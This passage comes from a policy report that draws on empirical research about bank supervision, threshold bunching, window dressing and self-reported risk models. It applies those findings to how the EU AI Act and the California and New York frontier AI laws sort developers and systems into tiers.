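Bank failures are hard to use as a measure of whether supervision works, because supervisors usually decide when to close a bank. At many state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, federal and state examiners take turns conducting examinations, and federal examiners tend to give the same bank a worse rating. Correia and colleagues used the chance variation in whose turn it was when the 2008 financial crisis began.

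Banks that happened to get stricter supervision admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, nearly as much as the average failure rate of 3.4%. But supervisors closed them about a year sooner, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. The reduction was around 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23%.

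This seems to contradict the evidence from the savings banks, which failed more often with less supervision. The difference is probably due to timing, because the savings banks lost their supervisors while they were still choosing which risks to take. By 2008 many banks had already made their bad loans, and the strictness of supervision mostly determined how soon the losses were acknowledged. If Congress judged an agency by how many of its banks failed, the agency would have a reason to leave insolvent banks open.

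### What supervision costs

The stricter supervision also reduced lending during the crisis. Banks cut every type of loan, including business loans that were relatively unlikely to default, and they cut staff and branches. Hirtle and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss of growth or profit at the banks that received extra hours of supervision.

Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied savings banks that got stricter supervisors after the government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, the agency that had overseen AIG. According to Correia and colleagues, lending increased because the new supervisors pushed banks to fix poor management and lending practices.

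These findings are compatible if steady supervisory attention costs little, while sudden strictness in a crisis forces a bank to shrink. This reading is plausible but not settled. In their literature review, *Bank Supervision*, Hirtle and Kovner conclude that closer supervision reduces risk-taking but find less agreement about its cost.

Some studies that seem to measure the cost of supervision mainly concern written rules. *Strong Wills, Strong Outcomes* (Ongena and Erten, 2026) found that banks below $250 billion in assets lent more and earned more after regulators stopped requiring them to plan for their own failure. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) examined 91 bank holding companies before and after the 2018 law that raised the thresholds. The large banks that benefited had lower compliance costs and higher profits but also took more risk.

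The most negative results come from comparisons between countries. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine's conclusion that in most countries stronger official powers hurt the development of banking and increase corruption in lending. His research measured supervisors' legal powers, not how much time they spend at a bank. Even so, it suggests that closer supervision works only if the supervisors are honest and reasonably independent.

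### Where an extra hour does most

An hour of supervision is more useful if the examiner can learn something that outsiders don't already know. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tested this with 25,245 ratings of US bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from the bank's previous rating, its accounts and, if it had one, its share price. These predictors explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from what examiners learned or how they judged it.

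Examiners departed further from the prediction when they visited in person, worked close to the bank, or rated a bank without publicly traded shares. The gap was smaller by about a third of its average size when the examination was off-site and the examiner was at least 50 miles away. On-site work made the most difference at privately held banks, which investors and journalists reveal the least about.

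A rating that differs from the predicted one isn't necessarily correct, though. When examiners were one grade tougher than predicted, the bank's assets were 5.9% smaller the next year and its capital ratios were higher. This shows that banks respond to ratings, but they might also respond to mistaken ones. When examiners were one grade more lenient than predicted, bad loans later rose by 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.3% of assets. If the leniency had reflected good news that only the examiners knew, bad loans should have fallen.

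Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners are persistently tougher than others, and that ratings were unusually lenient during the 2008 crisis and in the years before the 2023 failures. An agency that gives its examiners more access should therefore check their judgment, especially in good times.

Examinations also improve banks' published accounts. Banks often revise these accounts just after examiners arrive, and Correia and colleagues calculate that the revisions can explain up to half of a failing bank's loss of capital over its last five years. Supervisors can do some of this checking remotely. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) found that after Brazil's central bank intervened through its monitoring software, banks revealed inconsistencies in their risk reports and lent less to weaker firms.

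Fast growth is one sign that a bank needs more hours of supervision. In an earlier paper, *Failing Banks* (2024), Correia, Luck and Verner found that rapid asset growth is a strong warning sign of failure over the medium term, as Batista notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A bank that wants to grow quickly may have to accept borrowers other lenders turned down, and because their loans take time to go bad, the bank can look successful in the meantime.

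Rapid growth seems to have misled supervisors. Hirtle and colleagues found that, among banks of similar size and complexity, faster-growing ones received fewer supervisory hours, although the difference was no longer significant once they also accounted for ratings and other characteristics. Ratings are little help while a bank is still growing. In the last year before failure, 70% of failing banks had the worst possible rating, but over longer periods simple financial measures predicted failure better than ratings did. SVB's ratings also stayed good while it was growing fastest. Many fast-growing banks never fail, so growth is a better reason to send examiners than to impose a penalty.

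An agency can't use these natural experiments to decide whether to spend its next hour at a giant bank or a mid-sized one, because there are no banks similar to the giants that got less attention. The measured benefits are all at smaller banks, so there is good evidence that cutting hours there does harm, but not that the same hours would do less good at the largest banks.

### How far the results apply to AI

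Bank examiners have decades of data and know how to recognize a bad loan. An examiner at an AI developer has neither advantage and could spend hundreds of hours testing for the wrong danger. The estimated benefit of 20% more hours at a bank therefore can't be used to predict how much the same increase would reduce AI risk.

The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to AI, because the reasons for it aren't specific to banks. The owners of a savings bank kept the profits from a risky loan, while the insurance fund bore much of the loss if the bank failed. An AI developer that skips a safety test similarly benefits from an earlier release, while other people may suffer much of the harm. Developers, like banks, also supply many of the figures their overseers rely on, and banks often corrected theirs only when an examiner visited.

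Most of these studies also measure small changes to a system that already had trained examiners and a routine for using them. An AI agency would start with neither. Its first hours examining a developer could be unusually valuable, or they could achieve very little until its staff learned what to look for.

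## Statistical studies of firms changing their measured size or risk

Banks can change their measured size and reported risk, which the studies of supervision take as given. Economists have found evidence that some banks hold back their growth to stay below a threshold, shrink for a few days around the date on which regulators measure them, or report low estimates of their own risk when the rules let them use their own models.

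### Staying below a threshold

The number of banks normally falls smoothly as size increases. If banks avoid a threshold, there are more banks than expected just below it and fewer just above. Suppose a country would normally have 25 banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets and 21 with $10 billion to $11 billion. If it has 32 and 14 instead, about seven banks have probably limited their size to stay under a $10 billion threshold.

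It is hard to estimate how many banks would be near a threshold if the threshold did not exist. Researchers either use the sizes of banks before it was introduced or fit a smooth curve to the banks well away from it. They also check whether banks cluster at round numbers that have no legal significance.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this method to study the law that Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. Banks that passed $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on debit card fees and report to a new consumer protection agency. Above $50 billion, they also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for their own failure. After the law passed, banks bunched below both thresholds, which they had not done before. They did not bunch at $20 billion or $40 billion.

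The amount of bunching also shows what the duties cost. A bank holds back only if staying small costs it less than complying, so the two costs are equal for the largest bank that holds back. In the model that Alvero and colleagues built, the cost of the duties as a share of annual profit is:

Cost = 1 − (1 + ln r) ÷ r

Here r is the size this bank would have preferred, divided by the threshold, and ln is the natural logarithm. The largest bank to keep its assets below the $10 billion threshold would have preferred about $11 billion in assets. That makes r about 1.1 and the cost about 0.4% of profit. The duties at $50 billion added another 0.11% of profit. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year, or roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

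Banks' own estimates are much higher. Alvero and colleagues cite one survey that put the cost of the law at 1.8% of profits and another that put it at 9.9%, between three and 19 times their figure. The two surveys also differ more than fivefold. Banks have a reason to exaggerate the cost when they ask for lighter rules, and lawmakers should expect AI developers to have the same reason.

The method also has limits. It measures only the cost of duties that begin at a threshold, minus any benefit a bank gets from complying, such as cheaper funding. It also relies on an assumption about how quickly profit falls as a bank shrinks. If a bank that turns away business loses customers for good, the model understates the cost of staying below the threshold, and therefore the cost of the duties the bank avoids. Correcting this could narrow the gap with the surveys, but the error would have to be very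 large to close the gap with the higher survey estimate.

Alvero and colleagues also took the more conventional approach of comparing the legal, auditing and staff expenses of banks above and below the threshold, and found almost no effect. They do not conclude that the law cost banks nothing, because some costs, such as having to hold more capital, never appear as expenses, and the banks that would have found compliance most burdensome may have stayed below the threshold.

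Bunching can be pronounced even if the burden is small. A bank near its most profitable size loses little by shrinking slightly, because the last loans it makes earn hardly more than they cost. In this model, a bank shrinks to 9% below its preferred size to avoid a cost of 0.4% of profit. So a cluster of banks just below a threshold shows that they prefer to avoid the duties, but not that the duties are too heavy.

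### What happened when the thresholds moved

If duties cause bunching, relaxing them should reduce it. Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, and Alvero and colleagues estimated that the cost of crossing $10 billion then fell by about half, while the cost of crossing $50 billion almost disappeared. They had only about a year of data after the change.

Siedlarek and Wang had data up to 2023. Before the 2019 tailoring rule removed the $50 billion threshold, about three quarters of their observations of banks between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterward, that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

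Bunching also appeared at the new thresholds. Before the rule, banks between $80 billion and $120 billion were spread fairly evenly, but afterwards many more were around $90 billion. The change at $250 billion was weaker. Siedlarek and Wang think this is because a bank crossing $100 billion faces stress tests and liquidity requirements for the first time, whereas crossing $250 billion mostly tightens duties it already has. If so, regulators can reduce bunching by introducing a duty in a mild form and strengthening it at later thresholds.

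The new thresholds did not stop banks from growing. Five banks grew past $100 billion after the rule, compared with four before it, and four grew past $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and pandemic deposits and inflation were also making banks larger at the time. The evidence of bunching at $100 billion also relies on few banks. Siedlarek and Wang counted each bank once per quarter, so a handful of banks that stayed near $90 billion for several years could produce much of the bunching.

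They did not try to measure bunching at $700 billion, because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets. Regulators would have the same difficulty with frontier AI developers, which are so few that a gap just above a compute threshold could easily be chance. Regulators would need other evidence, such as a developer's internal plans, to tell whether it had deliberately stayed below the threshold.

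A threshold mainly slows banks that would otherwise have ended up only slightly above it. Banks that want to grow far beyond it, as SVB did, have little reason to stop below it, so they pay the cost of crossing it.

### Who pays when banks stay small

A bank that limits its growth to stay below a threshold has to turn some business away. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, studied who lost out at a much lower threshold, $250 million in assets. Regulators used it from 1995 to divide banks into two classes under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which encourages US banks to lend in poorer neighborhoods. Examiners assessed large banks about every two years and small ones every five. Large banks also had to pass additional tests of their investments and services, and to disclose where they made their small business loans.

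Banks soon clustered just below $250 million. Cespedes and colleagues estimate that between 1996 and 2004 banks kept their size below that threshold in about 600 cases, counting each bank once for every year it did so. Their estimate falls to about 410 if they compare actual bank sizes with a smooth curve instead of with bank sizes before the reform.

They then compared banks with $200 million to $250 million in assets just before the reform with other small banks. The banks near the threshold grew 4.4 percentage points a year more slowly afterward, mostly because they made fewer loans. They also became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject mortgage applications from people with low incomes or in poorer areas. Other banks did not make up for the lost loans. A rule intended to increase lending to poorer borrowers therefore reduced it at the banks trying to avoid the stricter tier,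 although most research finds that the Act increased such lending overall.

The effects may have extended beyond mortgages. In counties where more bank branches belonged to banks near the threshold, the share of small businesses fell slightly, and individual inventors received about 4% fewer patents. These results are less certain than the lending results because many other things affect how many businesses and inventors a county has.

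In 2005 regulators gave banks between $250 million and $1 billion a lighter test. Bunching at $250 million disappeared, as expected, but none appeared at $1 billion. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that banks near $1 billion had already paid for the staff and reporting systems that large banks needed, so avoiding the stricter tier would have saved them little. If most of a tier's cost comes from setting up these systems, an agency could reduce bunching by helping firms with the first year's work, without changing their duties. However, Cespedes and colleagues could not separate one-time from continuing costs, and their finding that loans became more profitable at banks just below $250 million points toward continuing costs.

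The 1995 rule also let banks stay in the lighter tier without staying small all year. A bank counted as small if its assets were below $250 million on December 31 of either of the previous two years, so it needed to be below the threshold only on that date every other year. Regulators chose two years partly to give growing banks time to prepare. The slower growth in lending suggests that many banks did limit their growth rather than just shrink briefly at year-end. The world's largest banks have more often reduced their measured size temporarily.

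### Shrinking for the reporting date

*Window dressing* means temporarily shrinking a measured quantity around the date it is reported. The best evidence concerns the score that regulators use to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed the score to measure how much damage a bank's failure could do.

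The score has five categories, each worth 20%: size, cross-border business, connections to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be for other firms to take over the bank's services. Each category has one to four indicators. For each indicator, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percent. If a bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in total exposures, its share is 2.5%, or 250 points. Because size is worth 20% of the score, this adds 50 points to the bank's score.

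The total determines how much extra capital the bank needs, as a share of its risk-weighted assets:

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |

Most of the indicators have traditionally been measured only on the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank with a score of 235 and €500 billion in risk-weighted assets could therefore reduce its capital requirement by €2.5 billion by shrinking enough on that day to lower its score by six points. Because the score depends on each bank's share of the total across banks, a bank that does this also raises the scores of banks that don't.

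*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) uses confidential quarterly data on 166 banks in the European Union from 2014 to 2020 to estimate what each bank's score would have been at other times of the year. At the end of the year, scores fell by about 5 points at ordinary banks and about 20 at G-SIBs. Some G-SIBs lost more than 70 points, which is most of the width of a band. Several dropped into a lower band year after year and rose again in the next quarter.

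Up to 13 banks would have needed more capital in at least one year if regulators had used the score from a neighboring quarter. Three of them would have joined the list of G-SIBs and the other ten would have moved up a band. Together they saved about €31 billion in capital.

Thirteen is the upper end of the range. Garcia and colleagues had to estimate the quarterly scores, and when they estimated the year-end scores the same way, the number fell to nine. They also had no quarterly data on banks outside Europe. If those banks shrank at year-end too, the European banks' shares fell by less than they appeared to. Even in an extreme scenario where worldwide totals fell by 15% in the last quarter, five banks changed bands on the more cautious method. On the other hand, banks also shrink before the end of other quarters, so a comparison with those dates probably understates how far year-end figures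 are from normal.

Banks might shrink in December for other reasons, including taxes, contributions to deposit insurance funds, and customers who close their own positions. But Garcia and colleagues found that G-SIBs with less capital to spare shrank more. They also found that some G-SIBs shrank no more than other large banks that report to the Basel Committee. National regulators already required these G-SIBs to hold at least as much extra capital, so a lower score would not have lowered their requirement. Taxes and customers' habits would not easily explain the difference between these G-SIBs and the others.

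Naylor, Corrias and Welz tested the cause more directly. Using quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 of the world's largest banks, they compared banks with scores just below a boundary between the table's bands with banks just above a boundary or far from one. The first group had the most to gain from shrinking, because a small rise in score would have raised their capital requirements. Before the extra capital requirements took effect in 2016, the two groups shrank by similar amounts at year-end. Afterward, the banks just below a boundary shrank significantly more.

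Naylor and colleagues focused on over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks trade directly with one another and whose value depends on things like interest rates. The global systemically important bank (G-SIB) score counts their face value, which is far larger than the money at risk. In 2022 the worldwide total was €634 trillion, and it typically fell by almost €70 trillion at the end of the year. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of that fall to the G-SIB rules. They found weaker evidence of this effect for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities.

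Banks can't know exactly where the boundaries will be, because their scores depend on what other banks do. Naylor and colleagues found that banks near a boundary seemed to aim well below it to be safe. Keeping a threshold uncertain can therefore make firms shrink more on the reporting date instead of discouraging them from trying to get below it.

### The banks' reply and the Basel remedy

Banks dispute the evidence. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the chief executives of the eight largest US financial institutions, compared the scores of US G-SIBs with those of 29 other US banks from 2018 to 2023. The other banks were far below the threshold and had no reason to manage their scores. In both groups, some scores rose in the last quarter of the year and others fell, and the Forum saw no clear difference between the groups. It suggested that tax planning, year-end accounting and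 contract renewals could explain the falls.

The comparison group is good, but the test is weak. It combines G-SIBs close to a boundary with those far from one, although only the first group has much to gain. It also compares percentage changes in the whole score, and a small bank's score can change by a large percentage for trivial reasons, which makes a difference between the groups harder to see. The Forum also complained that researchers had ignored other causes, but that objection doesn't work against Naylor and colleagues, because taxes and contract renewals existed before 2016 and affect banks on both sides of a boundary. They also estimate that other causes account for about half of the fall in derivatives.

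The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) cites research by Federal Reserve staff showing that US G-SIBs reduce their derivatives at year-end more than other US banks do. The US evidence of window dressing is therefore stronger for derivatives than for the G-SIB score as a whole. Overall, the European evidence is stronger than the US evidence.

The simplest remedy is to measure banks more often. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end figures with an average over the year, preferably of daily values. The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA objected that daily or monthly averages would be a major operational burden and asked for quarter-end figures, which banks can already produce.

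The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a bank normally has €1,000 billion in some indicator and can cut it to €900 billion for a few days at a time:

| How regulators measure the bank | Days on which it shrinks | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| One figure at year-end | Last 5 working days of the year | €900 billion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | Last 5 working days of the year | €975 billion |
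| Average of four quarter-ends | Last 5 working days of each quarter | €900 billion |
| Average of 250 working days | Last 5 working days of each quarter | €992 billion |

If a bank reports quarter-end figures, it can get the full benefit by shrinking four times a year instead of once. If it reports daily figures, shrinking for 20 days lowers the reported value by less than 1%, and it can report a much lower value only by being smaller for most of the year.

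The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on October 16. In March the Federal Reserve had proposed that US G-SIBs report averages of daily or monthly values, with daily values for items that are easy to trade, such as derivatives. It also proposed to reduce the jumps in required capital between bands, so banks would gain less from lowering their scores by a few points. According to Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, six US banks face higher requirements under the US version of the rules than under the Basel version.

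However, averaging also delayed SVB's move to a higher tier. Averaging makes it hard for a bank to lower its tier by shrinking for a week, but it is too slow to reflect the growth of a bank that doubles in size in a year. Regulators could address both problems by using the average or the latest figure, whichever is higher. Banks with a brief, innocent jump in size would then sometimes land in a higher tier and need a way to appeal.

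### Letting a bank estimate its own risk

A bank's capital requirement depends on how much it has lent and how risky the loans are. Each loan has a risk weight. If banks must hold capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, a €100 million loan with a weight of 100% requires €8 million in capital, and one with a weight of 50% requires €4 million. Under the standard approach, regulators set the weights. International rules adopted in the 2000s also let large banks calculate the weights from their own estimates, including the chance that each borrower will default. Lower estimates usually reduce the capital a bank must hold.

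These estimates rarely move a bank between tiers, but they give the bank similar control over how strictly the rules apply. They are also the closest banking equivalent to AI developers' tests of their own models.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks after the country adopted the new rules in 2007. Banks switched to their own models one group of loans at a time, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard approach. Default rates for loans under the banks' models were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than predicted. These loans had lower risk weights than loans under the standard approach, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money.

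Even a model built in good faith could have underestimated the unexpected losses of the 2008 crisis, but the crisis also hit the same banks' loans under the standard approach. The banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the extra risk. The models used to set capital requirements seem to have left out information that the banks used to set interest rates.

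Several US banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018) compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*. Because the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across a bank's whole portfolio of such loans, the estimates differed by as much as one percentage point. The estimates of banks with little capital also did less to explain the interest rates they charged, which again suggests that these banks knew more than they reported.

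This comparison can be made before any borrower defaults. It can show whether a bank's estimates are consistently lower than others' and whether the banks with the most to gain from low estimates are the ones giving them, but it can't show which bank is right. An overseer could look for the same pattern if several teams tested the same AI model for the same danger.

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading by reporting a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted how often actual losses exceeded the reported figure. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the figure substantially more often. The problem was worse at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress, which is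 when regulators most need accurate figures.

Capital rules already penalize banks whose trading losses exceed their reported risk figure too often, which discourages underreporting. But the penalty comes later, and a bank short of capital may care more about getting through the current quarter. The check also depends on having a result every trading day. An AI developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year could be wrong by a factor of 100, and overseers would probably see nothing unusual for decades.

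### Harmless and harmful responses

A firm's response to a threshold is harmless if the danger it poses falls along with its measured size or risk. A bank that would have grown to $104 billion but stops at $99 billion is smaller, and its failure would do slightly less damage. Regulators even want some of this response. Garcia and colleagues point out that the extra capital required of G-SIBs is partly meant to discourage them from becoming more important to the financial system. An agency that finds firms bunched just below a threshold should therefore not assume that they are cheating.

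Firms that stay small to avoid stricter rules can cause harm even when they don't threaten financial stability, as borrowers in poorer areas found after 1995. They can also help the largest firms. Alvero and colleagues simulated the effects of the post-crisis law and found that banks above $50 billion gained market share despite facing the strictest rules, because mid-sized banks limited their growth and fewer new banks opened. The effect was small, but it runs against the purpose of a system aimed mainly at the risks from giant banks.

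Bunching also becomes harmful if a firm stays below a size threshold but takes more risk in other ways. A bank with just under $100 billion in assets could rely more heavily on uninsured deposits without growing. The size distribution would look the same whether or not banks did this, so supervisors have to examine the risks that banks just below a threshold are taking.

Window dressing is harmful because the danger returns in January while the lower capital requirement lasts all year. It also creates a new danger, because when several of the largest banks withdraw from the same markets in the last days of December, their clients find it harder to trade or borrow, and a shock then would do more damage. Underreported risk is worse still, since the German banks' riskier loans came with lower capital requirements, and the banks with the least protection against losses had the most reason to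 report low figures.

An overseer can detect bunching from firms' published sizes if there are enough firms, and window dressing from more frequent measurements of the same quantity. To detect underreported risk, it needs either a record of what happened after each estimate or a second estimate from someone who gains nothing from a low one.

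## How AI laws assign tiers and where the texts leave room for avoidance

A bank can stay in a lighter tier only by turning away business or shrinking for a few days. An AI company can sometimes do so by describing its product differently, because the European Union sorts most AI systems by their makers' intended use. US states sort AI developers by computing power and revenue, which are harder to understate but may not reflect how dangerous a system is. The evidence here is mostly legal texts and close readings of them, which show what companies could do within the law but not how many do it.

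### How the EU sorts AI systems

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for things like chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, including the changes EU legislators made in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus.

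AI that serves as a safety component of a product is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to check that product's safety, as it does for many medical devices. Other systems are high-risk because their intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

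The company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, makes the first decision about the system's class. The provider also supplies most of the evidence for that decision, since a system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

A provider can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk after all. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also do at least one of the following:

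- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's judgment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

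A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register it in an EU database. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the provider must explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies, and why the system does no profiling. National authorities can ask to see this assessment.

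These safeguards have a large gap because they apply only to a provider that admits its system is on the list. If the provider decides that the system is not on the list, it has nothing to document or register, and the authorities may never hear of the system.

The penalties also give providers a reason to try for the lighter class. If an authority finds that an exempted system is high-risk, it orders the provider to make the system comply. The procedure provides for fines if the provider does not do so in time, or if it misclassified the system to escape the rules. A provider with a plausible argument can therefore claim the exemption and comply only if an authority objects. To fine the provider for the original classification, the authority would have to show that the provider meant to escape the rules.

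Providers assign the tier themselves. Even for most systems on the high-risk list, the provider then examines its own documents and declares that it meets the requirements.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applicants' CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The company has to ask whether the software counts as AI, whether its use is on the list, and whether the exemption applies.

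The software is an AI system if it infers its scores from the data. A program that only follows rules written by people, such as rejecting everyone without a driving license, might not count as one. The software's use is clearly on the list, which includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications" and to evaluate candidates.

Scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling, which rules out the exemption however the recruiter uses the score. The company therefore can't qualify by arguing that the score only prepares for a decision by a human recruiter. The score can also decide who has a chance, because a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the 20 with the highest scores.

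Small changes to the product can change the answer:

| What the software does | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles people |
| Recommends which jobseekers an agency should refer to employers | High-risk | It directly affects who gets an opportunity |
| Copies details from CVs into a standard form | Probably exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task, provided it does not judge the applicants |
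| Schedules interviews | Probably not on the list | It does not affect who is considered |
| Answers any office question, with hiring among the advertised uses | High-risk | Its maker promotes a listed use |

The second row follows an example from the European Commission, which runs an AI Act help desk for companies. The fourth row fits a reading by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) that administrative recruitment tools can fall outside the class if they do not limit access to jobs or cause discrimination.

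The last row is the hardest case, because a general chatbot can rank CVs even if its maker never mentions hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat the chatbot as high-risk if the maker presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote it.

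This stops a maker from using small print to avoid the high-risk class, but a maker that clearly excludes hiring in all its materials can still keep its chatbot out of that class. If an employer then sets the chatbot up to rank applicants, the employer may become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. A shop with ten employees is much less able to test a language model for bias than the company that built it. The rule is fair if the maker really tries to prevent this use, but much less fair if the maker only disclaims it.

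### What changed in 2026

The duties for listed systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Both were delayed mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The delay also gave companies 16 more months to launch systems that qualify for a permanent exception. Systems already on the market when the duties start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launches its CV scorer in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exception also gives companies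 a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make their systems safer.

The European Commission wanted to abolish registration for exempted systems. According to Paul, Weiss, Parliament and the Council of member states refused after objections from the EU's data protection bodies. They did shorten the registration entry. A provider must still name the exemption condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system.

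Companies save little, because they still have to write the full assessment, and overseers may lose more than companies gain. A journalist can no longer use the register to see why a company thinks its hiring tool is harmless, and a national authority cannot use it to find the exempted systems on sale in its country. The authority has to request assessments one at a time, without a summary to show which look doubtful.

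The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also created a tier for companies just too big to count as small or medium-sized, giving them some of the same relief, including simpler documentation and lower caps on fines. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these "small mid-caps" have fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. Legislators wanted to soften the jump a growing company faces, although head count is a poor guide to the harm its software can do.

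The draft guidelines mostly close loopholes. The Commission would assess linked systems together if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules "by strategic system design" (Slaughter and May, *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*). For example, a company could not split its CV scorer into separate tools for extracting facts, comparing them with the job description and sorting the results, and then claim that each performs a narrow task.

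The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Authorities must still take the guidelines into account when they review an exemption. The consultation closed on July 23. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

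### General-purpose models

The Act has separate tiers for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. All providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, though the requirements are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

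The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue with its notification that the model is an exception, but the model stays in the higher tier if the Commission finds the argument too weak.

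The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider indicators including the model's size, training data, capability test results, the tools it can use, and its number of users. It presumes that a model has wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

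US regulators had to justify placing MetLife in a stricter tier, whereas in the EU a developer whose model is above the compute threshold has to justify leaving the stricter tier. If the Commission is slow or understaffed, the model therefore stays in that tier by default. Below the threshold, the Commission has to find the model, test it and defend its decision to designate it. Nobody has to notify the Commission about these models, so its power to designate them depends on how much it knows about them.

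### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, uses a higher compute threshold and adds a revenue test. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a report when it releases such a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish and follow a safety framework.

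New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The Trump administration has opposed such state laws, and Congress could still override them.

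| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Role of the threshold | A presumption that the developer can contest | Part of the definition |
| Company size | Some relief for smaller companies | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
| What moves up a tier | The model | The developer |

California's fuller duties apply only to developers that pass both tests. In the US bank categories, by contrast, a high figure on any one of several measures can move a bank up. Requiring both tests spares more low-risk companies, but a dangerous developer also avoids the fuller duties if it fails either one. California's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but legislators have to enact them. The European Commission can change its own threshold without a new law, unless Parliament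 or the Council objects.

The revenue test can also cause a delay like the one at Silicon Valley Bank. If a developer earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, the fuller duties do not apply until January 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. By then, the developer may have released several new models.

### Ways to avoid a stricter tier

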